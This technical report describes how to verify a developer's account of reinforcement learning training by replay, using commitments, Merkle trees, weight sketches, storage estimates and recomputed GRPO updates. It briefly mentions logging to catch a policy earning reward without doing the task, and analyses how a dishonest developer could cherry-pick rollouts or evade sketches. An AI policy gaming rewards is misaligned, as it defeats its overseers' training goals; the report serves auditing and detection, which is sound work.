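# Replay verification of reinforcement learning and agent training

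## What replay verification is, and what reinforcement learning changes

Replay verification is a method for checking a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The developer keeps records during training. A verifier later picks some of those records, recomputes the part of the training they describe, and compares the results with what the developer recorded. The verifier might be a regulator, a foreign government under a treaty, or a customer who paid for the training. The finished model is poor evidence of how it was trained, because many different procedures could have produced a model that behaves the same way.

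Most work on replay verification concerns supervised training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The training data are generated during the run, which complicates nearly every part of a replay. The reinforcement learning version still uses most of the same techniques as the simpler supervised procedure.

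### Replaying supervised training

Training proceeds in steps. Before each step the developer's machines hold a training state: the model's weights, the optimizer's running averages of past gradients (its moments), the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. The step takes in a batch of examples and puts out a new state. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning that a client has outsourced, write this as

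$$T_i : (S_{i-1}, x_i) \to S_i$$

where $S_{i-1}$ is the complete state after the previous step, $x_i$ is the batch, $T_i$ is the computation that the developer declared and $S_i$ is the state it should produce. The verifier needs everything on the left and compares its result with the right. A saved copy of the weights alone will not do. Two runs with identical weights but different optimizer moments will part ways at the very next step.

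In the replay protocol, the developer periodically saves checkpoints, which are full copies of the training state, and gives the verifier commitments to the checkpoints and the data during training. A commitment is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the file but will no longer match if the developer later changes it. After the run, the verifier picks a segment at random. The developer reveals the checkpoint at the start of that segment and the batches that follow, and the verifier runs those steps itself. The segment passes if the end state matches the committed one. The protocol is secure because the developer must commit to its records before it learns which segment the verifier will check.

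How likely is a cheat to come to light? If $k$ of $N$ steps would fail a replay and the verifier checks $s$ steps, drawn uniformly without repeats, the chance of hitting at least one bad step is

$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1 - \binom{N-k}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}$$

Xia and colleagues calculate that ten checks over 200 steps have a 5.00% chance of hitting a bad step when there is one, 22.83% when there are five and 40.85% when there are ten. The number of bad steps, $k$, can be small even when many states are corrupted. One tampered step corrupts every state after it, but the later steps are still computed correctly from a corrupted start, so a check of any one of them alone will pass. Spot checks are therefore good at catching habitual cheating but weak against a single well-placed change, unless the replayed segment includes it.

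The proposal to enforce rules on large training runs this way goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which asks how a government could confirm that a company or another state had kept to agreed limits. In his design, the firmware on each AI chip saves a hash, at random moments, of whatever part of the model's weights is in the chip's memory. The developer must account for every hash with a training transcript containing the hyperparameters, the random seed, the training data in order, and intermediate checkpoints.

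Rerunning the whole transcript would cost as much as the original training, and hardware noise would make even two honest runs drift apart. Shavit therefore takes over a procedure from "proof of learning", a 2021 protocol by Jia and colleagues for showing who trained a model. The verifier chooses pairs of neighboring checkpoints, $k$ steps apart (here $k$ is a segment length), retrains only from one to the other, and accepts if

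$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

Here $W_{i+k}$ is the recorded weight vector at the end of the segment, $W'_{i+k}$ is the verifier's result, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance for numerical noise. To protect trade secrets, the replay runs on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

Later systems differ in how much mismatch they allow. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee of machines repeats stretches of training. The protocol fixes the optimizer, batch schedule and seeds but still allows for small differences between honest devices' results. Xia and colleagues force the arithmetic to be deterministic, and reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit across models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. An exact match is therefore attainable at that scale for supervised steps under controlled software.

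A matching replay does not prove that the developer actually did the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the verifier's task into faithfulness and uniqueness. A declaration is faithful if running the declared workload gives the claimed results, and unique if nobody could feasibly have produced it without doing that work. Replay tests faithfulness. Uniqueness needs further constraints, because a developer that trained on forbidden data might construct an innocent-looking transcript that ends at the same weights.

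Shavit suggests that the developer commit to its hyperparameters and data batches before training begins, so that a cheater would have to commit to a false transcript before knowing which weights it must produce. Baker and colleagues add that the verifier can require a verifiably random data order, which prevents any attack that depends on feeding examples in a specific order.

### Where the verification literature leaves reinforcement learning

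Both constraints assume that the data exist before the run. Shavit writes that it is "not obvious" how to extend advance commitment to online reinforcement learning, where nobody can know the training data ahead of time, and he leaves the problem open. Yet his own examples of facts a verifier might establish include the fraction of steps trained by reinforcement learning, and one of his sample rules would limit a model that had received more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code generation.

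Two years later, little had changed. Baker and colleagues mark random data order as inapplicable to training that generates its data as it goes. They suggest that the verifier could instead check that the developer did not generate the data in a way that helps an attack. For synthetic data in general, they suggest as one option that the developer hand over the program that made it. In reinforcement learning, that program includes the model as it was at a particular point in training and everything it interacted with, so this option leaves much of the problem unsolved. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also propose rerunning parts of declared workloads in a mutually trusted data center, but they concentrate on pretraining and say that agreements may later have to cover post-training or inference. In *ReplayAudit*, the client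 commits to the dataset before the first step, so that design also assumes a fixed dataset.

One part of replay verification, the check on how the training code updates weights, still applies to reinforcement learning, because the update is calculated the same way wherever the batch came from. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier check that the code computes each new set of weights as the old set plus a simple function of gradients, with each gradient taken from a loss computed on a batch. They note that this form covers the optimizers that reinforcement learning algorithms use.

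### One reinforcement learning step

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of existing text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalizing it for undesirable ones. The report distinguishes rewards that reflect human preferences from "verifiable" rewards, which depend on factual correctness in areas such as mathematics and code.

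A step begins when the training software draws a set of prompts from a collection of tasks. The policy, which is the model being trained, then attempts each prompt several times. The policy assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and each token is a random draw from those probabilities, so attempts at the same prompt differ. One complete attempt is called a rollout. An inference engine, software built for fast text generation, normally produces the rollouts, and a separate program, the trainer, computes the updates.

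On many tasks the policy also runs code, calls a search tool, edits files or exchanges messages with another model. Whatever responds to these actions is the environment, and its responses become part of the text that the policy continues. A finished rollout therefore contains both tokens that the policy generated and tokens from the environment.

Next a grader turns each rollout into a reward. The grader may be a comparison with a known answer, a suite of software tests, a model trained to predict human preferences, another model acting as judge, or a person. In the simplest case the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

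Raw rewards say little about how to change the policy, since a success on an easy prompt carries less information than a success on a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, credits to Shao and colleagues (2024), handles this by comparing rollouts of the same prompt with one another. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO does without it. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

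$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\mu_r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose four rollouts out of sixteen succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If the grader had passed one more rollout, the successes would stand at about +1.48 and the failures at about −0.67. A single changed grade alters all sixteen advantages. When all sixteen rewards are equal the numerator is zero, and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

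The trainer then adjusts the weights to reduce a clipped loss. In its standard form, for one prompt $q$ with rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$, this is a sum over every token $t$ of every rollout $i$, plus a penalty:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i,t}\frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)}{G\,|o_i|} + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

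with

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights that the trainer is adjusting, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy they define, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the rollouts. $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$, $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before it in that rollout, and $|o_i|$ is the rollout's length, counting only the tokens that the policy chose. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much more or less likely the token has become since generation. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement, and some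 runs set it to zero.

Clipping removes the incentive to change any one token's probability too much based on one batch. For example, if a token from a successful rollout had a probability of 0.30 at generation and now has 0.40, the ratio is 1.33. This is above the ceiling of 1.2, so the token stops contributing to the gradient of the reward term. For a failed rollout, the same happens once the ratio falls below 0.8. When the trainer makes only one update per batch, starting from the exact weights that generated it, every ratio should equal 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping can take effect when the trainer makes several updates from one batch, or when the rollouts come from slightly older weights.

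### Four questions in place of one

In supervised training the batch $x_i$ is an input that the developer can fix, hash and hand over before the run starts. The reinforcement learning batch is itself the output of a computation:

$$b_i = R(\theta_{i-1}, q_i, \xi_i, e_i)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the weights at that point in the run, $q_i$ is the prompts, $\xi_i$ is the random draws that picked each token, and $e_i$ is everything from outside the policy, namely the environment's responses and the grader's rewards. The developer can't know batch 500 without first carrying out the 499 steps before it. It can commit to the prompts, hyperparameters, seeds and grader's code before the run, but to the rollouts only as they are generated.

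| | Pretraining | Post-training with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | An existing corpus, in an order the developer can fix beforehand | Existing prompts, plus rollouts that the changing policy writes during the run |
| Randomness | Initial weights and data order | Choice of prompts, the draw of every token, chance events in the environment |
| Software engines | A trainer | A trainer and an inference engine, plus tool and grader software |
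| Outside dependencies | None once the corpus is in storage | Possibly sandboxes, websites, other companies' models, human graders |

Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, and for replay purposes that belongs with pretraining.

Checking that the update was computed from the recorded batch is the part of replay verification closest to the supervised protocol. A verifier can freeze the recorded rollouts and rewards, treat them as a supervised batch, and recompute the new weights. Engineers already do something similar for other reasons. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to speed up training and inference software, replays two frozen batches of 4,096 items each through 64 consecutive GRPO updates to guard against speed-ups that break the learning. It includes deliberate failures as controls, one with no update and one with the wrong learning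 rate.

Recomputing the update exactly would not show where the rollouts came from. A developer could generate 64 attempts at each prompt and record only the 16 it preferred, or splice in text from a different model, and the update would still match. So the verifier also has to check whether this policy, with the weights it had at that moment, produced these tokens using the declared sampling procedure. The supervised protocol has no equivalent check, because there the developer never claims that the model wrote the data.

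A verifier needs to check whether the environment responded as recorded, because the policy's tokens may be genuine even if the tool outputs between them are false. Rerunning the tools requires the right starting conditions. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model trained for office-style work, replays an episode by reconstructing the files, services, tools and session state on which each action operated. Some responses cannot be reproduced. *Pollard* (2026), a system for controlling and replaying AI agents, treats a second run against a model hosted by another company as a new random experiment, not an exact replay.

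Finally, the verifier has to check that the grader gave these scores to these rollouts. Each reward is only a single number, but rewards determine which behavior the training strengthens. A developer that wanted to hide what it was training for could leave every rollout intact and change only the scores. If the grader is a test suite, the verifier can easily run it again with the same version and the same files. A judging model raises the same problems as checking generated text, and a human grader may score the same rollout differently the next day.

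Cryptography can help answer these questions, but it is not enough on its own. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) logs every environment transition and optimizer update of a reinforcement learning run in a hash chain, where each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before. The paper states that an intact chain and an exact environment replay show that nobody altered the stored record afterwards and that the record can be regenerated in the recorded environment, but they don't establish whether the claimed training procedure produced it.

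### How much compute is at stake

A verifier could neglect reinforcement learning if it were only a small final part of training. Developers publish little about how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning "thin". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes pretraining as highly compute-intensive and post-training as only moderately so.

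*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, makes a stronger claim. It reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model, after a 20-fold increase in reinforcement learning on the same base. Reinforcement learning would then account for more than half of the compute used in the two phases combined. The post also claims that post-training now exceeds pretraining at frontier laboratories generally. A second-hand report about one coding model is not enough evidence for that, but it does suggest that a share above half is possible in practice.

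Studies differ on how best to split a training budget between reinforcement learning and earlier stages. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divided fixed budgets between reinforcement learning and an intermediate phase of further text training, giving reinforcement learning 20%, 50% or 80%. These shares were chosen for the experiment, and the budgets exclude pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models of 20 million to 680 million parameters and found that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the budget once the pretrained model is strong enough. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining keeps the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. The two 2026 results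 don't measure what large developers do, and models of at most 680 million parameters are a weak guide to a frontier run.

Counts of arithmetic operations also understate how much hardware reinforcement learning uses. Epoch AI's training cost estimates assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses them less efficiently. At the middle of both ranges, a reinforcement learning phase with half as many operations as pretraining would take the same number of chip-hours. This matters to a verifier who tries to account for every chip-hour in a data center.

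Reinforcement learning also involves different kinds of operations. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides GRPO's compute into generating rollouts, updating the policy and evaluating rewards, and argues that papers should report this division along with the total. Much of the work is inference, the same activity as serving a finished model to users. Some arms-control proposals would restrict communication between servers to hinder training while allowing inference. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that such limits might not slow reinforcement learning much, because it needs little communication. If a verifier cannot tell training from inference from the outside, it has more reason to examine the developer's account of what the chips were doing.

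### The example run

A hypothetical run illustrates what these checks involve. A developer uses GRPO to train a pretrained dense model of 70 billion parameters for 1,000 steps ("dense" means that the model uses every parameter to process every token). Each step uses 256 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and 10,000 tokens per rollout. That makes 4,096 rollouts and about 41 million tokens per step, or about 4.1 million rollouts and 41 billion tokens over the run.

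Training takes six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb that *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* uses in its accounting. If the trainer passes over each batch once, the updates take about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations a step. Generating the rollouts adds roughly a third, since it needs only the forward pass. The total is about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations a step and $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ for the run, excluding the grader, the tools and any reference policy. This is a modest run, at about 4% of the $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ operations that Shavit lists for pretraining Chinchilla, a 2022 language model of the same size.

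An NVIDIA H100, a common data-center chip, performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak. At the 5 to 20% utilization that Epoch AI assumes, one step would take a single chip 1.3 to 5.3 days, and repeating the whole run would take 1,300 to 5,300 chip-days.

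## What the developer must record while the run is under way

Developers normally discard each batch of rollouts after the trainer has used it to update the weights, and *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes this as typical practice. Training no longer needs the batch, but a verifier does. Since nobody can recover most of its contents afterwards, the developer has to set up extra logging before the run starts.

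Some teams already keep detailed logs to check whether a policy is earning reward without doing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises logging every rollout in full so that engineers can use old runs to investigate new questions. During the training described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), the team audited its logs every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in each round across 147 environments. The log of each session included every tool result, every error and the reason the session ended. Logging on this scale is evidently practical, but a replay also needs details that this kind of debugging doesn't, such as the exact weights used to generate each token.

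### The record of one rollout

A complete record has these fields:

| Field | Contents | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Task identifier, place in the prompt order, exact prompt tokens | To confirm that the task comes from the list the developer committed to |
| Tokens | The number that identifies each token, with a mark on those the policy chose | To rebuild the batch exactly |
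| Policy version | The weights behind each stretch of tokens | To load the right weights |
| Seed and sampling settings | Random seed, temperature (how strongly sampling favors likely tokens), any cut-off for unlikely tokens, inference engine version | To repeat the random draws |
| Token probabilities | The inference engine's probability for each token the policy chose | To compare with its own calculation |
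| Expert routing | The parts of the network that processed each token, in mixture-of-experts models only | To send each token through the same parts again |
| Tool calls and replies | Every action and response, errors, times, the reason the rollout ended | To check the environment |
| Grader version | Hash of the test files, or the weights and instructions of a judging model | To run the same grader |
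| Reward | The final number and its components | To recompute the advantages |
| Use | The training step that used the rollout, or the reason for discarding it | To see what the developer left out |

The developer has to store tokens as numbers rather than text because several token sequences can spell the same text. For example, a policy might write a word as two tokens where the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would use one. Each token's probability depends on the exact sequence before it, so changing one token alters the probabilities of every later token.

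In agent training this conversion happens at every turn. The software around the policy parses a reply into a message, runs any tool calls, and rebuilds the conversation as text for the next turn. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal, sometimes with more than 300 tool calls per task. It lists three ways that rebuilding the conversation changes the tokens: the tokenizer's standard split of the text replaces the one the policy sampled, the template drops earlier reasoning, and a tool call comes back with different spacing. The training system keeps the token numbers the inference engine produced and tokenizes only new text. A check of 1,402 samples found no mismatch among the tokens the policy was trained on.

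*Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system from the company RadixArk in which a server stores the tokens, their probabilities and the expert routing after each turn. The server also checks whether a message the agent sends back matches the stored one. Its loosest setting compares only the sender's role and the visible text, so two turns that called different tools can count as the same message. The trainer then keeps a call the agent never made, and the software reports no error, so an honest developer could unknowingly hand over a false record.

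The routing field is needed for mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights among many subnetworks called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token, and tiny numerical differences can change which ones it picks. In an example from *Miles v0.1*, the inference engine picks experts 2 and 7 while the trainer, with the same weights, picks 2 and 8. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a remedy called rollout routing replay, in which the system saves the engine's choices and the trainer reuses them. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable. Developers therefore have their own reasons to collect these routing choices, though not necessarily to keep them.

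Routing takes far more space than tokens. The model in *T1* uses eight experts in each of its 48 layers, so storing each choice in four bytes takes 1,536 bytes per token. A token's number and probability together take eight. Collecting the routing added less than 3% to rollout time. The example run's model is dense and has no routing to store, but if the run used a model like the one in *T1*, its routing records would fill about 63 TB. Storing each choice in one byte, which is enough to identify any of that model's 256 experts, would reduce this to 16 TB.

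The developer must record more than the final number in the reward field. In *T1*, the reward is normally the number of tests passed divided by 20. If the detailed test report is missing or unreadable, the software instead gives 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one. If a task has four tests and a rollout passes them all, it therefore receives 0.2 when the report is readable and 1 when it isn't. A verifier who saw only the reward could not tell whether it came from a grading error or the fallback rule. The record of tool replies is also weak evidence on its own because it comes from the developer's own software, but an independent capture of network traffic could support it.

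Finally, the record has to cover rollouts that never reached the trainer. *Miles v0.1* discards a group of rollouts if generation timed out, if a filter rejected the group (typically because every attempt earned the same reward), or if the weights that generated it had become too old. Yang and colleagues start 560 rollouts for each step, train on the first 512 to finish, and cut off the rest. These rules have ordinary engineering purposes, but a developer could use similar ones to hide that it was selecting the rollouts it prefers. Which 512 finish first also depends on machine timing, which no random seed can reproduce. The developer must therefore record the members of each batch and their order.

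### Rollouts written by several policies

In the simplest training loop, the inference engine waits for each update before it starts the next batch, so every rollout is generated by a single policy version. But a few rollouts run much longer than the rest, and most of the chips sit idle while those finish. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating rollouts and updating weights at the same time.

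Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, take this further with in-flight weight updates. After each training step, the inference engine pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues the sentences it was in the middle of writing. The early tokens of a long rollout thus come from older weights than the late ones. If a rollout takes time $t_{\text{gen}}$ to generate and a training step takes $t_{\text{train}}$, the oldest tokens can be as many as

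$$g_{\max} = \lceil t_{\text{gen}} / t_{\text{train}} \rceil$$

updates behind when the trainer uses them. Suppose a rollout in the example run takes 20 minutes and a training step takes five. Four updates then arrive while the policy is writing, about one every 2,500 tokens.

In-flight updates make training considerably faster. Piché and colleagues used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with 128 H100 chips, and it reached the same reward in about half the time a conventional loop took. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly released language model, credits in-flight updates and related engineering with up to four times the throughput on the same hardware, without loss of accuracy. A rule requiring one policy version per rollout would therefore slow training considerably.

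Besides the model versions and switching points, the record must show whether the inference engine kept or rebuilt its key-value cache at each switch. This cache stores intermediate results for tokens the engine has already processed, so that it need not repeat the work for each new token. PipelineRL keeps the old cache after an in-flight update, so the next token depends on both the new weights and results that the old weights produced, a combination that matches no single version of the model. Piché and colleagues found that keeping the cache moved token probabilities only slightly further from those of the newest policy than recomputing it did. The difference did no visible harm to training, but it could prevent an exact replay.

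Other systems interrupt generation between training steps. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RollVerify*, pause unfinished rollouts while the trainer updates the weights and resume them under the new policy. Their system stores each segment with the probabilities it had under the policy that wrote it, which is much of what a verifier would want. The "verification" in the name has nothing to do with auditing. It measures how far the policy has drifted since it wrote a token, using the probability ratio $\rho_t$ from the GRPO loss:

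$$D_t = \left| \rho_t - 1 \right|$$

The software cuts an unfinished rollout at the first segment whose average drift is too high, then at the first token over a second limit, and the new policy continues from the cut. This reduced training of an 8-billion-parameter model from 98.1 to 57.5 GPU-days, with average accuracy of 57.2%, compared with 57.3% for the conventional loop. Resuming rollouts without the cuts took 51.6 GPU-days, but accuracy fell to 45.9%. The developer must record each cut, because a verifier can't tell from the finished text where the software removed tokens and the new policy took over.

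Existing version labels are often too coarse for replay. *Miles v0.1* rates a whole group of rollouts by the oldest weights used anywhere in it, which is a sensible way to decide when to discard a group but doesn't show where the weights changed. The system in *Motif 3* (2026) tags each rollout with one policy version, but it can change weights mid-rollout while keeping the old cache, and the tag doesn't show where in the text that happened. Yang and colleagues' system is easier to audit because it lets current requests finish before loading new weights, so each request to the engine has exactly one version.

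For the other designs, the developer can add one entry per stretch of tokens, giving its starting position, policy version and cache treatment. Five 16-byte entries for each of the example run's 4.1 million rollouts would take only about 0.3 GB. The weights take more storage, because a single batch may contain tokens from several policy versions, and a verifier who wants to check those tokens needs the weights for every version.

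### Sealing the record before the draw

As in supervised replay, the developer must commit to its records before the verifier selects what to check. It does this by sending the verifier a hash of each step's records as soon as the step finishes.

A Merkle tree lets one hash cover many rollouts. The developer hashes each rollout's record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. The example run has 4,096 rollouts per step, so each step's tree has 12 levels. With 32-byte hashes, the roots for all 1,000 steps take 32 kilobytes. The developer can later prove that a rollout belonged to step 500 without revealing the other 4,095. The proof consists of that rollout's record and the 12 neighboring hashes along its path to the root, which take another 384 bytes.

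This privacy matters because an archive of rollouts is nearly as valuable as the trained model. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* reports that a base model regained the performance of the original run when it was trained only to imitate the archived rollouts in their original order, with no information about which ones had succeeded. Someone with the base model and the full archive could skip the expensive search for good behavior, so developers have good reason to resist handing the archive over.

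A hash chain then fixes the order of the steps. If $m_i$ is the record of step $i$, containing its Merkle root and the hashes of the training states before and after, the developer computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. A change to step 400 would alter every later link. The contents of $m_i$ need some care. *Auditability Is Not One Property* limits its core hash for an update to the step number, the gradient and the checkpoints on either side, so that a harmless change to an annotation doesn't look like a change to the training.

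The verifier should choose what to check only after the seal. Xia and colleagues draw random numbers then, but they acknowledge that the numbers come from a local source and that no independent party confirms the time of sealing. A treaty partner would probably want a public beacon, a service outside either side's control that publishes random numbers on a schedule. Xia and colleagues also note that a batch hash doesn't prove that the batch came from the declared dataset. In reinforcement learning, the developer could address this for prompts by building a Merkle tree over the prompt list before the run and later proving that each sampled prompt is in the list.

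### Sketches of the weights in Training Witnesses

Sealing the weights at every step is slower than sealing the rollouts, because the system has to process 140 GB each time in the example run, and several times more for the full training state. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce this work with a sketch, a short summary of the weights that the chips can compute quickly. For each weight matrix $\theta^{(j)}$, the software computes

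$$r^{(j)} = \theta^{(j)} Q_j$$

where $Q_j$ is a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns than $\theta^{(j)}$. It then hashes the results together into one value. Some changes to the weights leave $r^{(j)}$ as it was, but they can't be small edits to a few weights. If $Q_j$ has $l$ columns, an invisible change to any row must alter at least $l+1$ weights in it. With rows of 8,192 weights and a sketch 1% as wide, that means at least 83.

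The protocol handles each step in this order:

1. The software records the sketch of the current weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the batch.
2. The trainer performs the update, and the software records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
3. The software computes a random number from these entries and a secret key. With a checking rate of 1%, one step in a hundred is due for replay.
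4. If the step is due, the software immediately repeats the declared update, compares the sketch and the optimizer state, and also compares one weight chosen at random.
5. The software signs the entry, adds it to the chain and replaces the signing key.

The secret key prevents the developer from computing the random number itself. Otherwise, the developer could make trivial changes to a dishonest record until the draw did not select it for checking. At a 1% checking rate, 99 of every 100 attempts would succeed.

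Liu and Sharma tested the protocol on ordinary language-model training, using models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, with 1% of updates replayed, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The protocol accepts any self-contained update function, so it should work for a reinforcement learning update on a recorded batch, but it does not check how a policy generated that batch.

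The guarantee against a determined attacker is weaker than the test results suggest. If an attacker alters about 1% of the weights at each step in a way that the sketch can't detect, and leaves the optimizer state correct, only the comparison of one random weight can catch the change. The proven chance of detection is then about 0.01% per step, or roughly 10% over 1,000 steps. But in Liu and Sharma's tests on a 100-million-parameter model, the sketch exposed every reported attempt to find weights that would change the model's behavior on chosen texts without changing the sketch.

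Liu and Sharma's fast version also relies on an obfuscated program on the developer's own machines to protect the secret key. An AI agent failed to forge a valid record in eight hours, but they did not commission a professional security audit. This protection may be enough for the public leaderboard of training runs they built, but it would be weak against a state.

### How much storage the example run needs

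For a replay after the run, the developer has to keep the weights themselves, because a sketch can confirm that a set of weights is the right one but can't restore them. The weights take up most of the storage.

The example run produces about 41 billion tokens. Storing four bytes for each token's ID and four for its probability takes about 330 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. The 16-bit weights take two bytes per parameter, or 140 GB per copy, so saving a copy at each of the 1,000 steps takes 140 TB. A full training state also includes the 32-bit master weights and the two optimizer moments. *Miles v0.1* puts these at 12 bytes per parameter, which brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 GB per state and 980 TB for the run. The developer could save a seventh of this by leaving out the 16-bit weights, since they are only a rounded copy of the master weights.

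Saving fewer checkpoints is the obvious economy. One training state every 50 steps makes 20 states, or about 20 TB. The verifier pays for this in compute: to check a random step, it must first replay an average of 24.5 others to reach the starting state. Liu and Sharma analyze the same trade-off for copying optimizer states out of a chip's memory. If saving a state costs $\gamma$, replaying a step costs $\epsilon$ and the verifier checks a fraction $p$ of steps, then saving every $N$ steps costs

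$$\frac{\gamma}{N} + \frac{\epsilon p (N-1)}{2}$$

per training step. For small $p$, the cheapest interval is about $\sqrt{2\gamma/(\epsilon p)}$. If saving and replaying cost the same and the verifier checks 1% of steps, the developer should save a state about every 14 steps, which comes to some 70 TB in the example run.

The 16-bit weights allow a much larger saving, because reinforcement learning changes few of them from one step to the next. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for 400 steps with GRPO. On average, about 99% of the 16-bit weights were identical before and after a step. Across eight steps, more than 98% stayed the same.

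The cause is rounding. The optimizer adjusts the 32-bit master weights, but the model computes with a copy rounded to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits. A rounded weight $w$ typically changes only when its master copy has moved by about $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. One step at the learning rate in these experiments moves the master weight by about 0.000003, so it would have to move in the same direction for about 26 steps before the rounded copy changed.

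Miahi and Belilovsky use this to send new weights from the trainer to the inference engine. Their software transmits only the changed values, which takes 140 MB per step instead of 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the receiver rebuilds the weights bit for bit. A developer could archive these patches. At the same ratio, the example run would need 1.4 GB per step.

| What the developer keeps | Storage for 1,000 steps |
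|---|---|
| Tokens and probabilities | 0.33 TB |
| 16-bit weights, full copy every step | 140 TB |
| 16-bit weights, changed values only | 1.4 TB, plus one full copy to start from |
| Full training state, every step | 980 TB |
| Full training state, every 50 steps | 20 TB |

The figure of 1.4 TB depends on a 70-billion-parameter model behaving like models a tenth of its size or smaller, which these experiments didn't test. A higher learning rate would also change more weights per step, although Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable above a rate of about 0.000005. Patches don't help with full training states. About 99% of parameters received a nonzero gradient at each step, so almost all the master weights and optimizer moments change.

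The two ways of reducing storage work well together. Patches let the verifier recover the policy that generated any token, which it needs to check rollouts, and the training state saved every 50 steps lets it replay updates. With the tokens and probabilities, these records take about 21 TB, roughly 2% of the storage needed to save the full training state at every step.

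## Recomputing a policy update from recorded rollouts

Once the developer has recorded a batch of rollouts and their rewards, the verifier can replay the policy update much as it would a supervised step:

$$S_i = T_i(S_{i-1}, b_i, c)$$

Here $b_i$ is the recorded batch, which replaces the supervised examples, and $c$ is the set of declared settings. The main difference is that a supervised batch contains only text, while the reinforcement learning loss also uses the rewards, the probability each token had when the policy chose it and, in some mixture-of-experts runs, the expert routing.

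### The order of work

1. The verifier loads the last checkpoint before the chosen step, checks it against its committed hash, and replays any steps in between.
2. It loads the recorded batch, checks it against the step's Merkle root, and arranges the rollouts in their original order and mini-batches.
3. It recomputes each rollout's advantage from the recorded rewards.
4. It runs the recorded tokens through the trainer, computes the loss and its gradient, and takes the optimizer step. If the developer split the batch into four mini-batches, the verifier takes four optimizer steps.
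5. It compares the new training state with the one the developer committed to.

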